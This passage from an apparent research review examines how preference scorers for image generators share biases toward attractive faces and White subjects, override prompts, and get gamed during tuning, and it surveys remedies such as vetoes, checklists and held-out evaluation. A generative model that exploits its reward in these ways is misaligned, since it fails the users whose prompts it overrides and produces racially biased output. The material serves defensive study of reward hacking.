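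The group also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. When attractive AI faces competed with less attractive real ones, the AI faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning roughly 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, though the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. The group chose the pairings to expose the problem, so they don't show how much any actual leaderboard is distorted.

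To test the scorers, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 celebrity photographs with a model that changes one labeled attribute at a time, such as hair color or age. With 40 attributes and four edit strengths, this produced 16,000 faces. They scored each face with the prompt "a photo of a face" and measured the correlation between edit strength and score.

| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Other strong correlations |
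|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Not among its top five | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |
| CLIP | Not among its top five | Heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |

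Attractiveness was the strongest correlate of score for four of the five preference models. PickScore and HPSv2.1 build on CLIP, but plain CLIP does not show this pattern, so it appears to come from the preference votes rather than the backbone. HPSv3 shows the same pattern with a different backbone. A developer who combines scorers with different backbones to get independent errors would therefore still have this error in common across them.

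When a language model wrote a caption for each face, ImageReward's scores no longer correlated with attractiveness, but those of the other four preference models still did. Its instructions were the only ones that didn't mention beauty, which fits the difference between the two groups in the ranking study. But ImageReward also has a different backbone and different annotators, so the wording may not fully explain the result.

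Editing attractiveness can also change other things, including image quality. Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the preference models whose training data included real images. The correlation was weaker, at 0.35 in each of two datasets, but editing artifacts can't explain it.

In one comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, generated an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. GPT-Image-2, from 2026, generated an unattractive version of the same face without obvious flaws. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older model's picture higher. Neither averaging these four scores nor taking the lowest would have corrected the ranking. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

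Generators pick up the same preference. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, and tuned a smaller diffusion model, trained only on celebrity faces, with PickScore. In both cases the faces became more attractive as tuning went on, according to a separate model that predicts attractiveness from 0 to 1. They also became younger and more often female. The two generators differ too much to show which scorer has the stronger effect.

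The preference can also override the prompt. The group used ReNO, which adjusts only the starting noise, to raise the HPSv2.1 score of images for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". After 20 steps, the average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo.

An effect this large would have been hard to predict from ordinary images. Across 50,000 images from five other tests of generators, including FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, predicted attractiveness correlated only weakly with the scores of PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 (0.07 to 0.35). Optimization can turn a weak tendency in ordinary images into the most visible change in optimized ones.

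Mannering and colleagues then corrected the scores by adding a multiple of predicted attractiveness, chosen so that the corrected score carried little information about attractiveness. For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, this cut the score's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested the correction on finished images, not in training, and it depends on a separate model to predict attractiveness.

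### Changes in race and gender

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used ReNO in *Bias at the End of the Score*, but with prompts that didn't specify race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". For each prompt, they first searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender. They then optimized the noise against one scorer and classified the race and gender of the person in the resulting image by comparing it with portraits of people who had stated their own.

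On average, 89.2% of subjects who were not White at the start appeared White after optimization with HPS, compared with 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Subjects who started as White overwhelmingly stayed White.

Images made from noise chosen to produce a subject the generator rarely makes may be fragile, so that almost any optimization returns them to the generator's default. The result for CLIP suggests that this could explain some of the change. But the subjects kept their original race more often when Abdel Magid and colleagues minimized the scores instead of maximizing them, so it also matters whether the score is being raised or lowered.

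HPS and ImageReward also ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest when they directly scored sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race and gender. The order held even when the prompt used an unflattering word, such as "dishonest". An ensemble of these two scorers would combine different backbones, data and instructions but would still favor White subjects.

The scorers agreed less on gender. Optimizing with ImageReward turned more than 39% of female subjects into male ones. In the portraits that Mannering and colleagues optimized with HPSv2.1, 61 subjects changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. The prompts and generators differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results don't suggest that the scorers shift gender in the same direction. Of the scorers tested, PickScore most increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as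 sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones.

### Pictures that are meant to be unattractive

A preference shared across scorers does the most harm when the user has asked for something else. Guo, Qian and colleagues took 300 ordinary captions and used a language model to rewrite them to request features that usually lower a picture's rating, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a bleak mood. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The scorers then scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model labeled which picture matched that prompt better, and its labels agreed closely with human ratings.

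| Scorer | Chose the better match |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The other accuracy figures in the paper imply that the better match was nearly always the unattractive picture. A scorer that gave ugly pictures higher scores would therefore have done well, and the percentages mainly show how often each scorer ranked the attractive picture above the one that better matched the prompt. BLIP and CLIP, which were trained on captions rather than preference votes, did best, so understanding the prompts was evidently not the main difficulty.

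Each new version of HPS did worse on unusual requests, although the newer versions are better at predicting typical preferences. HPSv3, whose training data excluded contested pairs, usually chose the conventional picture. That exclusion is a plausible cause, but HPSv3 also differs from earlier versions in other ways. The scorers' results varied widely, which is evidence against a uniform taste. PickScore chose the requested picture in most cases, even though it strongly favors attractive faces.

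Guo and colleagues ran a narrower test on emotions. They generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, and used each scorer to compare the happy and edited versions against a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the angry face higher 19% of the time, ImageReward 55%, HPSv2 70% and BLIP 96%. For sadness, the figures were 44%, 77%, 88% and 95%.

HPSv3 also undervalued deliberate effects in real photographs. The group collected 2,928 photographs with features such as intentional blur or film grain, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. Even when the prompt specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture an average of 5.9 points higher, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

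### Shared errors and contestable tastes

The preferences that scorers share partly reflect real human preferences, so they are not necessarily mistakes. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward matched people's overall judgments of images better than several general vision-language models that are now old, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, people preferred the images that each of the three scorers had picked.

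The earlier formula, score = quality + error, assumes that each picture has one true quality, but in matters of taste, quality depends on the viewer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer golden light and 40% prefer gray light. A scorer that learns their votes perfectly rates golden light higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the reference model makes both equally often, the ideal tuned model at β = 1 makes 60% of its pictures golden, matching the vote, while at β = 0.1 it makes 98% golden.

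The minority's preferred look disappears because tuning amplifies a modest majority. Averaging ten scorers trained on similar votes leaves the majority's lead at 0.41 and the result at 98%. Better annotation wouldn't help either, since each scorer already predicts the votes correctly.

A shared error is different because even the person who wrote the prompt would reject the result. If someone asks for an unattractive face and gets an attractive one, the scorers have misjudged how well the image matches the prompt, which most of them are supposed to measure. It is also an error when a face with misshapen eyes outscores a sound one because it is prettier. The ranking study shows how a preference and an error can start from the same vote. Choosing the prettier face is reasonable when the question is about aesthetic preference but mistaken when it is about fidelity, and a scorer trained on a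 mixture of such questions can't tell the two apart.

Changing a subject's race fits neither description well. Some annotators may have preferred White faces, but even a majority preference for them would not justify changing a subject's race when the prompt doesn't specify one.

The company Krea made a similar distinction between objective and subjective goals when it released FLUX.1 Krea, a generator tuned to its own team's taste. In a statement quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea accepts broad preference data for goals such as anatomy, legible text and match to the prompt, but says of aesthetics that "it's almost adversarial to mix different aesthetic tastes together." If one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, Krea argues, merging their preferences produces a model too weakly biased toward either style to please them.

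This is the reverse of the golden-light problem, in which most people lean the same way and tuning exaggerates the lean. Here, opposed tastes cancel. In the second four-look case, cancellation preserved variety under an averaged reward but not under the lowest score. Whether mixing tastes produces blandness thus depends on how the developer combines them and how hard the generator is tuned. The quoted statement gives reasoning but no experiment. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model matched the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests, which suggests that a narrower taste need not make a generator unpopular.

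### Do differently tuned models end up looking alike?

None of the experiments above tunes one generator to several different ensembles and then measures whether the results look alike. The nearest evidence comes from *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), which used CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.1 in turn as the reward for the same method. It found that PickScore and HPSv2.1 gave comparable visual quality, but this does not show that the resulting images shared a style.

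The tests by Guo and colleagues come closer to answering this question because they include models tuned to different rewards. The table shows each model's average HPSv3 score for the pictures it made when asked for unattractive features. HPSv3 scored these pictures against the original captions, so a high score means the picture still looked conventionally attractive.

| Generator | Tuned to | HPSv3 score |
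|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | No further tuning | 9.07 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore | 12.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No further tuning | 6.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 6.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 10.68 |

Tuning to PickScore and tuning to HPSv2.1 with CLIPScore each moved the images about four points toward what HPSv3 rewards, against the prompt's request. Tuning to GenEval, which only checks objects, left this score unchanged. Preference tuning itself therefore seems to push images toward the same polished look, even when the rewards differ.

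The FLUX model in the second row, from *DanceGRPO*, was also tuned on an ensemble. Including CLIP in the reward did not preserve the model's ability to make unattractive pictures, even though CLIP usually scores the unattractive picture as the better match. In about 64% of cases, the model's picture for the rewritten prompt showed the requested features no better than its ordinary picture did. The PickScore model was not significantly worse than its untuned version on that measure, so the scorers' shared preference did not affect the two models equally.

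Pictures can score higher on HPSv3 without looking alike, because they can be polished in different ways. Generators can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to scorers. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues say that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics, but they give no measurement of this, and Krea sells a model meant to offer an alternative. They also describe two other routes to a common look. Even a small share of AI-generated images in the pretraining data biased the output. A language model that expanded users' short prompts also tended to settle on one "house style" when image rewards dominated its training, and Krea had to use a separate reward for diversity throughout.

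A direct test would start from one generator, tune copies of it to ensembles with no scorers in common, and compare the directions in which the copies moved. For a given prompt, let m₀ be the average style embedding of the reference model's images, and let m_A and m_B be the averages after tuning to ensembles A and B. The quantity

cos(m_A − m₀, m_B − m₀)

is near 1 if both copies changed in the same way and near 0 if the changes were unrelated. Simply measuring the distance between the two copies would not be enough, since they start out identical and could look alike because neither had changed much. Repeating the tuning with the same ensemble and a new random seed would show how high the cosine can realistically get, and tuning to an object checker would show how much similarity arises without any preference scorer.

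## Which scorers are worth adding, and how can the result be checked?

A new scorer helps an ensemble most when it catches flaws that the existing scorers miss. Distorted objects and bodies are an obvious target, since they appeared in all four of the training runs by Hong and colleagues. The full results for the group's 202 pairs of clean and distorted pictures show how poorly existing scorers detect such flaws:

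| Scorer | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Distorted picture scored higher | Accuracy, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-style aesthetic model | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

UnifiedReward is rarely wrong but often gives both pictures the same score. When it does, the other scorers determine which picture gets the higher combined reward, and HPS does little better than chance on these pairs.

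### A scorer for visible defects

ArtifactReward is the group's own addition. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. If p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of the two answers, the score is

p_no / (p_yes + p_no).

The group used about 200 labeled examples to improve the question and did not change the model's weights. An automatic procedure finds the examples that the current question gets wrong, reviews a sample of them, and writes new versions of the question. It keeps the versions that make the correct answers most probable, then repeats. The final question lists things to look for, such as odd lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The paper does not describe keeping the tuning examples separate from the 202 test pairs, so the 80% may be too high.

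Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. The table compares the resulting model with T2I-R1 on the WISE benchmark, which GPT-4o grades.

| Reward | Realism, 1B | Beauty, 1B | Overall, 1B | Realism, 7B | Beauty, 7B | Overall, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | **0.596** | 0.379 | 0.570 | **0.676** | 0.516 |
| The same plus two prompt-match scorers (T2I-R1) | 0.495 | 0.568 | 0.392 | 0.593 | 0.673 | 0.516 |
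| The same plus ArtifactReward | **0.577** | 0.521 | **0.401** | **0.647** | 0.588 | **0.523** |

Adding one scorer for a neglected flaw improved the overall score more than adding two scorers for something the detector already partly covered. But the overall gain on the larger model is tiny, and adding ArtifactReward to the pair left that model's total unchanged on a second benchmark, LMM4LMM. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower beauty grades to less saturated color. If GPT-4o overrates saturated pictures, the drop may not be a real loss, but the group did not ask people to compare the tuned models.

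These runs don't fully test whether a scorer with different errors adds more than another preference scorer, because none adds a second preference scorer to HPS. The closest evidence is from Ban and colleagues, whose checklist improved on PickScore alone while an ensemble with more preference scorers did worse.

Defect scorers need little data. *ArtifactLens* (2026) finds that hundreds of labels are enough to detect artifacts with a vision-language model. *Diagnose-to-Generate* (2026) uses a scorer that also marks where each defect is, so that training can penalize that part of the picture.

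### Checklists, constraints and vetoes

The full system by Ban and colleagues combines three rewards, including a preference score and the checklist of requested content. The preference score comes from either PickScore or a scorer that the group trained on about 5 million votes from Arena. The checklist's questions form a tree, so if a picture contains no mandala, the question of whether the mandala is symmetrical is automatically answered "no".

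A checklist of requested content can encourage clutter, because extra objects make a "yes" more likely. One prompt specified that children's toys appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model tuned to a preference score and the checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The third reward, for constraints, therefore checks the picture for things the prompt rules out or does not call for.

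Details that the prompt doesn't mention are sometimes welcome, however. The prompt "cat in red moccasins" leaves the setting open, while a request for a spaceship with no background rules one out. A language model sorted the roughly 10,000 training prompts by how much freedom they allow, and the constraint reward applied only to the 3,140 it labeled strict. The model's choice between strict and not strict matched human labels for 89.5% of a sample of 400 other prompts.

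With PickScore as the preference score and Gemini as the judge, the tuned model's win rate over the untuned one was 58.1% with this gate, 57.7% with no constraint reward, and 52.0% when the constraint reward applied to every prompt. Adding a scorer can therefore make results worse if it also acts on prompts where its criterion doesn't apply.

The group next examined 205 failures of the best first-stage model and found two recurring hacks. The model added garbled, unrequested text, and it drifted toward photorealism even when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. For the second stage, the group trained another model with a detector for each hack. The photorealism detector compares the new picture with the untuned model's picture for the same prompt, because style drift is hard to judge from one image.

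The detectors act as vetoes. Let z be the standardized preference score, and let v be 1 if a relevant detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise. Training then uses

z − v · max(z, 0).

A picture with z = 1.5 and garbled text gets a preference reward of 0, while one with z = −0.5 keeps its −0.5. The generator gets no reward just for passing the detector. When the group instead added the detectors' results as an ordinary reward, the win rate with PickScore was 41.9%, compared with 57.1% for the veto. The veto is mild, though, because a hacked picture with a preference reward of 0 still ranks above a clean one with −0.5 unless the other rewards reverse the order.

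In the third stage, the group averaged the weight changes of the first two models. The table shows win rates over untuned FLUX.2-dev.

| Reward or model | PickScore version, Gemini | PickScore version, GPT-5.4 | Arena version, Gemini | Arena version, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and checklist | 57.7% | 53.7% | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Stage 1: gated constraints added | 58.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% | 56.1% |
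| Stage 2: vetoes added | 57.1% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Stage 3: average of both models | **62.6%** | **62.3%** | **66.0%** | **57.2%** |

The 95% intervals extend about 2.5 points on either side, so Stage 2 roughly matches Stage 1. The constraint reward adds between 0.4 and 7.4 points, depending on the judge and the preference scorer. (The paper's text gives gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points with Gemini, but its table shows 5.3 and 0.4.) Averaging two checkpoints from the same Stage 2 run gave only 56.1% with PickScore, which suggests that Stage 3 benefited from combining models trained on different rewards.

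Human votes on Arena are clearer evidence for the first stage than for the later ones. Stage 1 accounted for about 57 points of the final model's 69-point gain in Arena score. The remaining 12 or so points could be noise, since the margins of error are about 13 points.

Training the preference scorer on more votes also helped. The Stage 1 win rate was 53.7% when the group trained the scorer on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 votes, and 64.2% with the full set. More data for one scorer can thus help as much as adding another scorer.

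### Does patching converge?

The results don't show whether repeated audits and vetoes would eventually remove all the hacks. On the 1,000 evaluation prompts, the Stage 1 model clearly lost to the untuned model on 204 and the Stage 2 model on 234, with 92 losses in common. The Stage 2 model therefore avoided 112 of the Stage 1 model's losses but had 142 new ones. Two training runs would differ somewhat anyway, and the new losses may not be hacks. A second audit would have shown whether new hacks had replaced the old ones, but the paper reports only one round.

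*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that, for AI systems in general, each fix for reward hacking tends to lead to gaming along some unmonitored dimension. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for reinforcement learning. If the repaired reward agrees with all the preferences collected so far, and its best policy no longer changes from one repair to the next, then under some further assumptions that policy is at least as good as the reference policy.

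This guarantee rules out hacking only as He and colleagues formally define it, so a generator could still lose much of an earlier gain. It is also unclear whether repairs to an image scorer would ever reach such a stable point, since people can label only a small share of the pictures a generator might make.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, automate the repairs. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward. Whenever the generated pictures scored higher on average than reference pictures, they retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to tell the two groups apart and score the references higher. The tuned model reached nearly the same PickScore as one tuned to a fixed scorer (22.78 against 22.82), and people preferred its image quality 70% of the time. But some of PickScore's bias remained, and image quality was still worse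 than the untuned model's.

The reference pictures came from another generator, Qwen-Image. A scorer trained this way may learn to reward whatever distinguishes Qwen-Image's pictures, including their style. In a separate experiment, the group used anime pictures as references and moved the generator toward that style. If many developers used this method with the same references, their generators could start to produce similar-looking pictures.

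Updates to a scorer also need information from outside the training loop. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied generators that can also judge their own pictures. They kept the judge unchanged while tuning the generator, and the rank correlation between the judge's scores and those of a panel of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and the best correlation after each retraining fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

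### Making one scorer less exploitable

A developer can also make a single scorer harder to exploit. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* replaces the score r(x) with the lowest score among slightly altered versions of the image:

r_flat(x) = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ),

where δ is a small change to the pixels and ρ limits its size. Searching all such changes would be slow, so the method takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the image, the result is approximately

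r(x) − ρ‖g‖.

The method penalizes an image whose score would drop sharply after a tiny change. It applies the same idea to the generator's weights by changing them slightly in the direction that lowers the score before computing the update.

This method resembles a worst-case ensemble, but its "members" are the same scorer applied to slightly different pictures. The developer therefore needs no second scorer, only extra gradient computations at each update. However, the members all have the same broad preferences.

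The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the training reward. AlignProp is a gradient method, like DRaFT, and sends the gradient back through a random number of steps.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
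| ReFL, flattened | **35.81** | **22.13** | **0.90** |

With AlignProp, training on the ordinary reward lowered PickScore, but flattening the reward raised it. Flattening also raised the training score by 7 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from steadier training, since gradients sent back through many steps can explode. The improvement was much smaller with ReFL, which was already working well. On Stable Diffusion 3, flattening raised ReFL's PickScore only from 22.37 to 22.41.

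The paper also reports that score sharpness was negatively correlated with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67) during a training run. This is weak evidence that sharpness causes hacking, because any two quantities that change steadily over a run will be correlated. The human study had only 17 participants, and the paper calls it supporting evidence. The experiments don't measure diversity within a prompt. Flattening can be combined with an ensemble, and in tests with two or three scorers it raised the held-out ImageReward score by 0.01 to 0.08.

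### Checking the tuned model

Each of the following checks should compare the ensemble-tuned model with both the untuned generator and the best model tuned to a single scorer. Without the single-scorer comparison, a developer can't tell whether the additional scorers helped.

The easiest check is to use a held-out scorer whose backbone and preference data differ from those of the training scorers. HPSv3, for example, is a poor choice after training on PickScore, because its training set includes PickScore's data. The scorer must also work as an evaluator. Shen and colleagues tested this by tuning a model on each scorer's choices and checking whether that scorer rated the model highly. CLIPScore, VQAScore and Perception Encoder sometimes rated such a model below the untuned one or one tuned on random pairs.

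With several held-out scorers, the joint domination and collapse rates can show losses that don't appear in the averages. But scorers with different backbones can still share errors, such as a preference for attractive faces. A scorer that agrees with people on ordinary pictures may also stop agreeing with them on heavily tuned ones, as happened with the judge and the panel in Chen and Pan's experiment. A checklist that scores each criterion separately helps with prompt details. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a picture optimized for HPSv3 scored highly but violated the prompt, and the separate scores exposed the problem.

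People should then compare two pictures at a time, shown in random order, without knowing which model made each. Asking about beauty, match to the prompt and image quality separately is better. When Mao and colleagues did this, with 12 evaluators and 100 prompts per setting, they found that tuning to PickScore improved beauty but reduced image quality. A single overall vote could have hidden that trade-off. With one independent vote per prompt, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way for 100 prompts and about 3 for 1,000. Adding votes on the same prompts reduces the margin less than adding prompts, because the result still depends on which prompts were chosen.

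Human raters can favor the same attractive faces and polished finish as the scorers do, and comparing single pictures can't reveal repetition. Raters may also overlook small defects unless asked about them. A vision-language model can check more images, but its error counts are less reliable than its rankings. In *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026), people found anatomical errors in 97.5% of the untuned SDXL's pictures, while Gemini 3 Pro found them in 87.3%. Both found fewer errors after tuning, and their judgments matched 82% of the time.

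People can catch reward hacking before a final comparison by reviewing sample pictures from several checkpoints. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), hacking became visible at about step 1,020 with each of two scorers. Faces and objects became stiff and frontal, and invented details accumulated.

Diversity needs a separate check, with many seeds per prompt and an image encoder not used in training. Chen and Pan's experiments show that neither quality nor diversity can be inferred from the other. When they rewarded a generator for its own estimate of how well a picture matched the prompt, GenEval fell by 7.6 to 9.4 points, but diversity stayed at 0.85 to 0.91. Rewarding its confidence in removing noise instead lowered diversity to between 0.56 and 0.60, while GenEval changed by no more than 0.3 points. Measuring diversity within each prompt doesn't show whether images for different prompts look alike.

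That similarity is important because, as Liang and colleagues observe, hacking of preference scorers often appears as recurring styles, colors or visual templates. The cosine test for comparing two tuned models can be adapted to compare prompts. Let d_p be the change in the average style embedding for prompt p after tuning. The average of

cos(d_p, d_q)

over pairs of different prompts is near 1 if tuning changed the style of every prompt in the same way. With few seeds, noise in the averages will lower this figure. A high value isn't necessarily bad, since the common change could be a useful one, such as less blur, so someone has to look at the pictures.

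The last check uses prompts that ask for an unpopular look, such as dim light, flat color, a plain face or a crude drawing. These prompts reveal failures like the photorealistic drift that Ban and colleagues found. People, or a model trained on captions, should judge whether the requested feature is present, because preference scorers often give such pictures lower scores. Each prompt needs an ordinary counterpart, because otherwise a generator that makes everything dim and crude would pass. The check still covers only the looks included in the prompts.

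### What extra scorers cost

Small scorers need little computation individually, but several together can slow training. In Chen and Pan's setup, a training step took 2.5 seconds with no outside scorer, 7.4 seconds with the panel of three, and 10.4 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Checklists can require much more computation. Ban and colleagues generated 1,152 pictures per update, with an average of 18 questions each, so one update could require about 21,000 answers. Their judge reduced the work by answering questions in batches and skipping those that depended on a failed one.

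A developer doesn't have to score every picture with every model. Chen and Pan used the generator's own score for most pictures and the score from a panel of three preference scorers for one in 16. This took 2.6 seconds per step and raised the score on GenEval, an outside benchmark, from 0.495 to 0.544. When the panel scored every picture, the GenEval score rose only to 0.515, but the panel's own standardized score rose by 1.39, compared with 0.12 when it scored one in 16.

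A scorer used in training can no longer serve as a held-out scorer. Few public scorers have both separate data and a separate backbone, so a developer may do better to keep the most independent one for evaluation, even if adding it would improve the ensemble.
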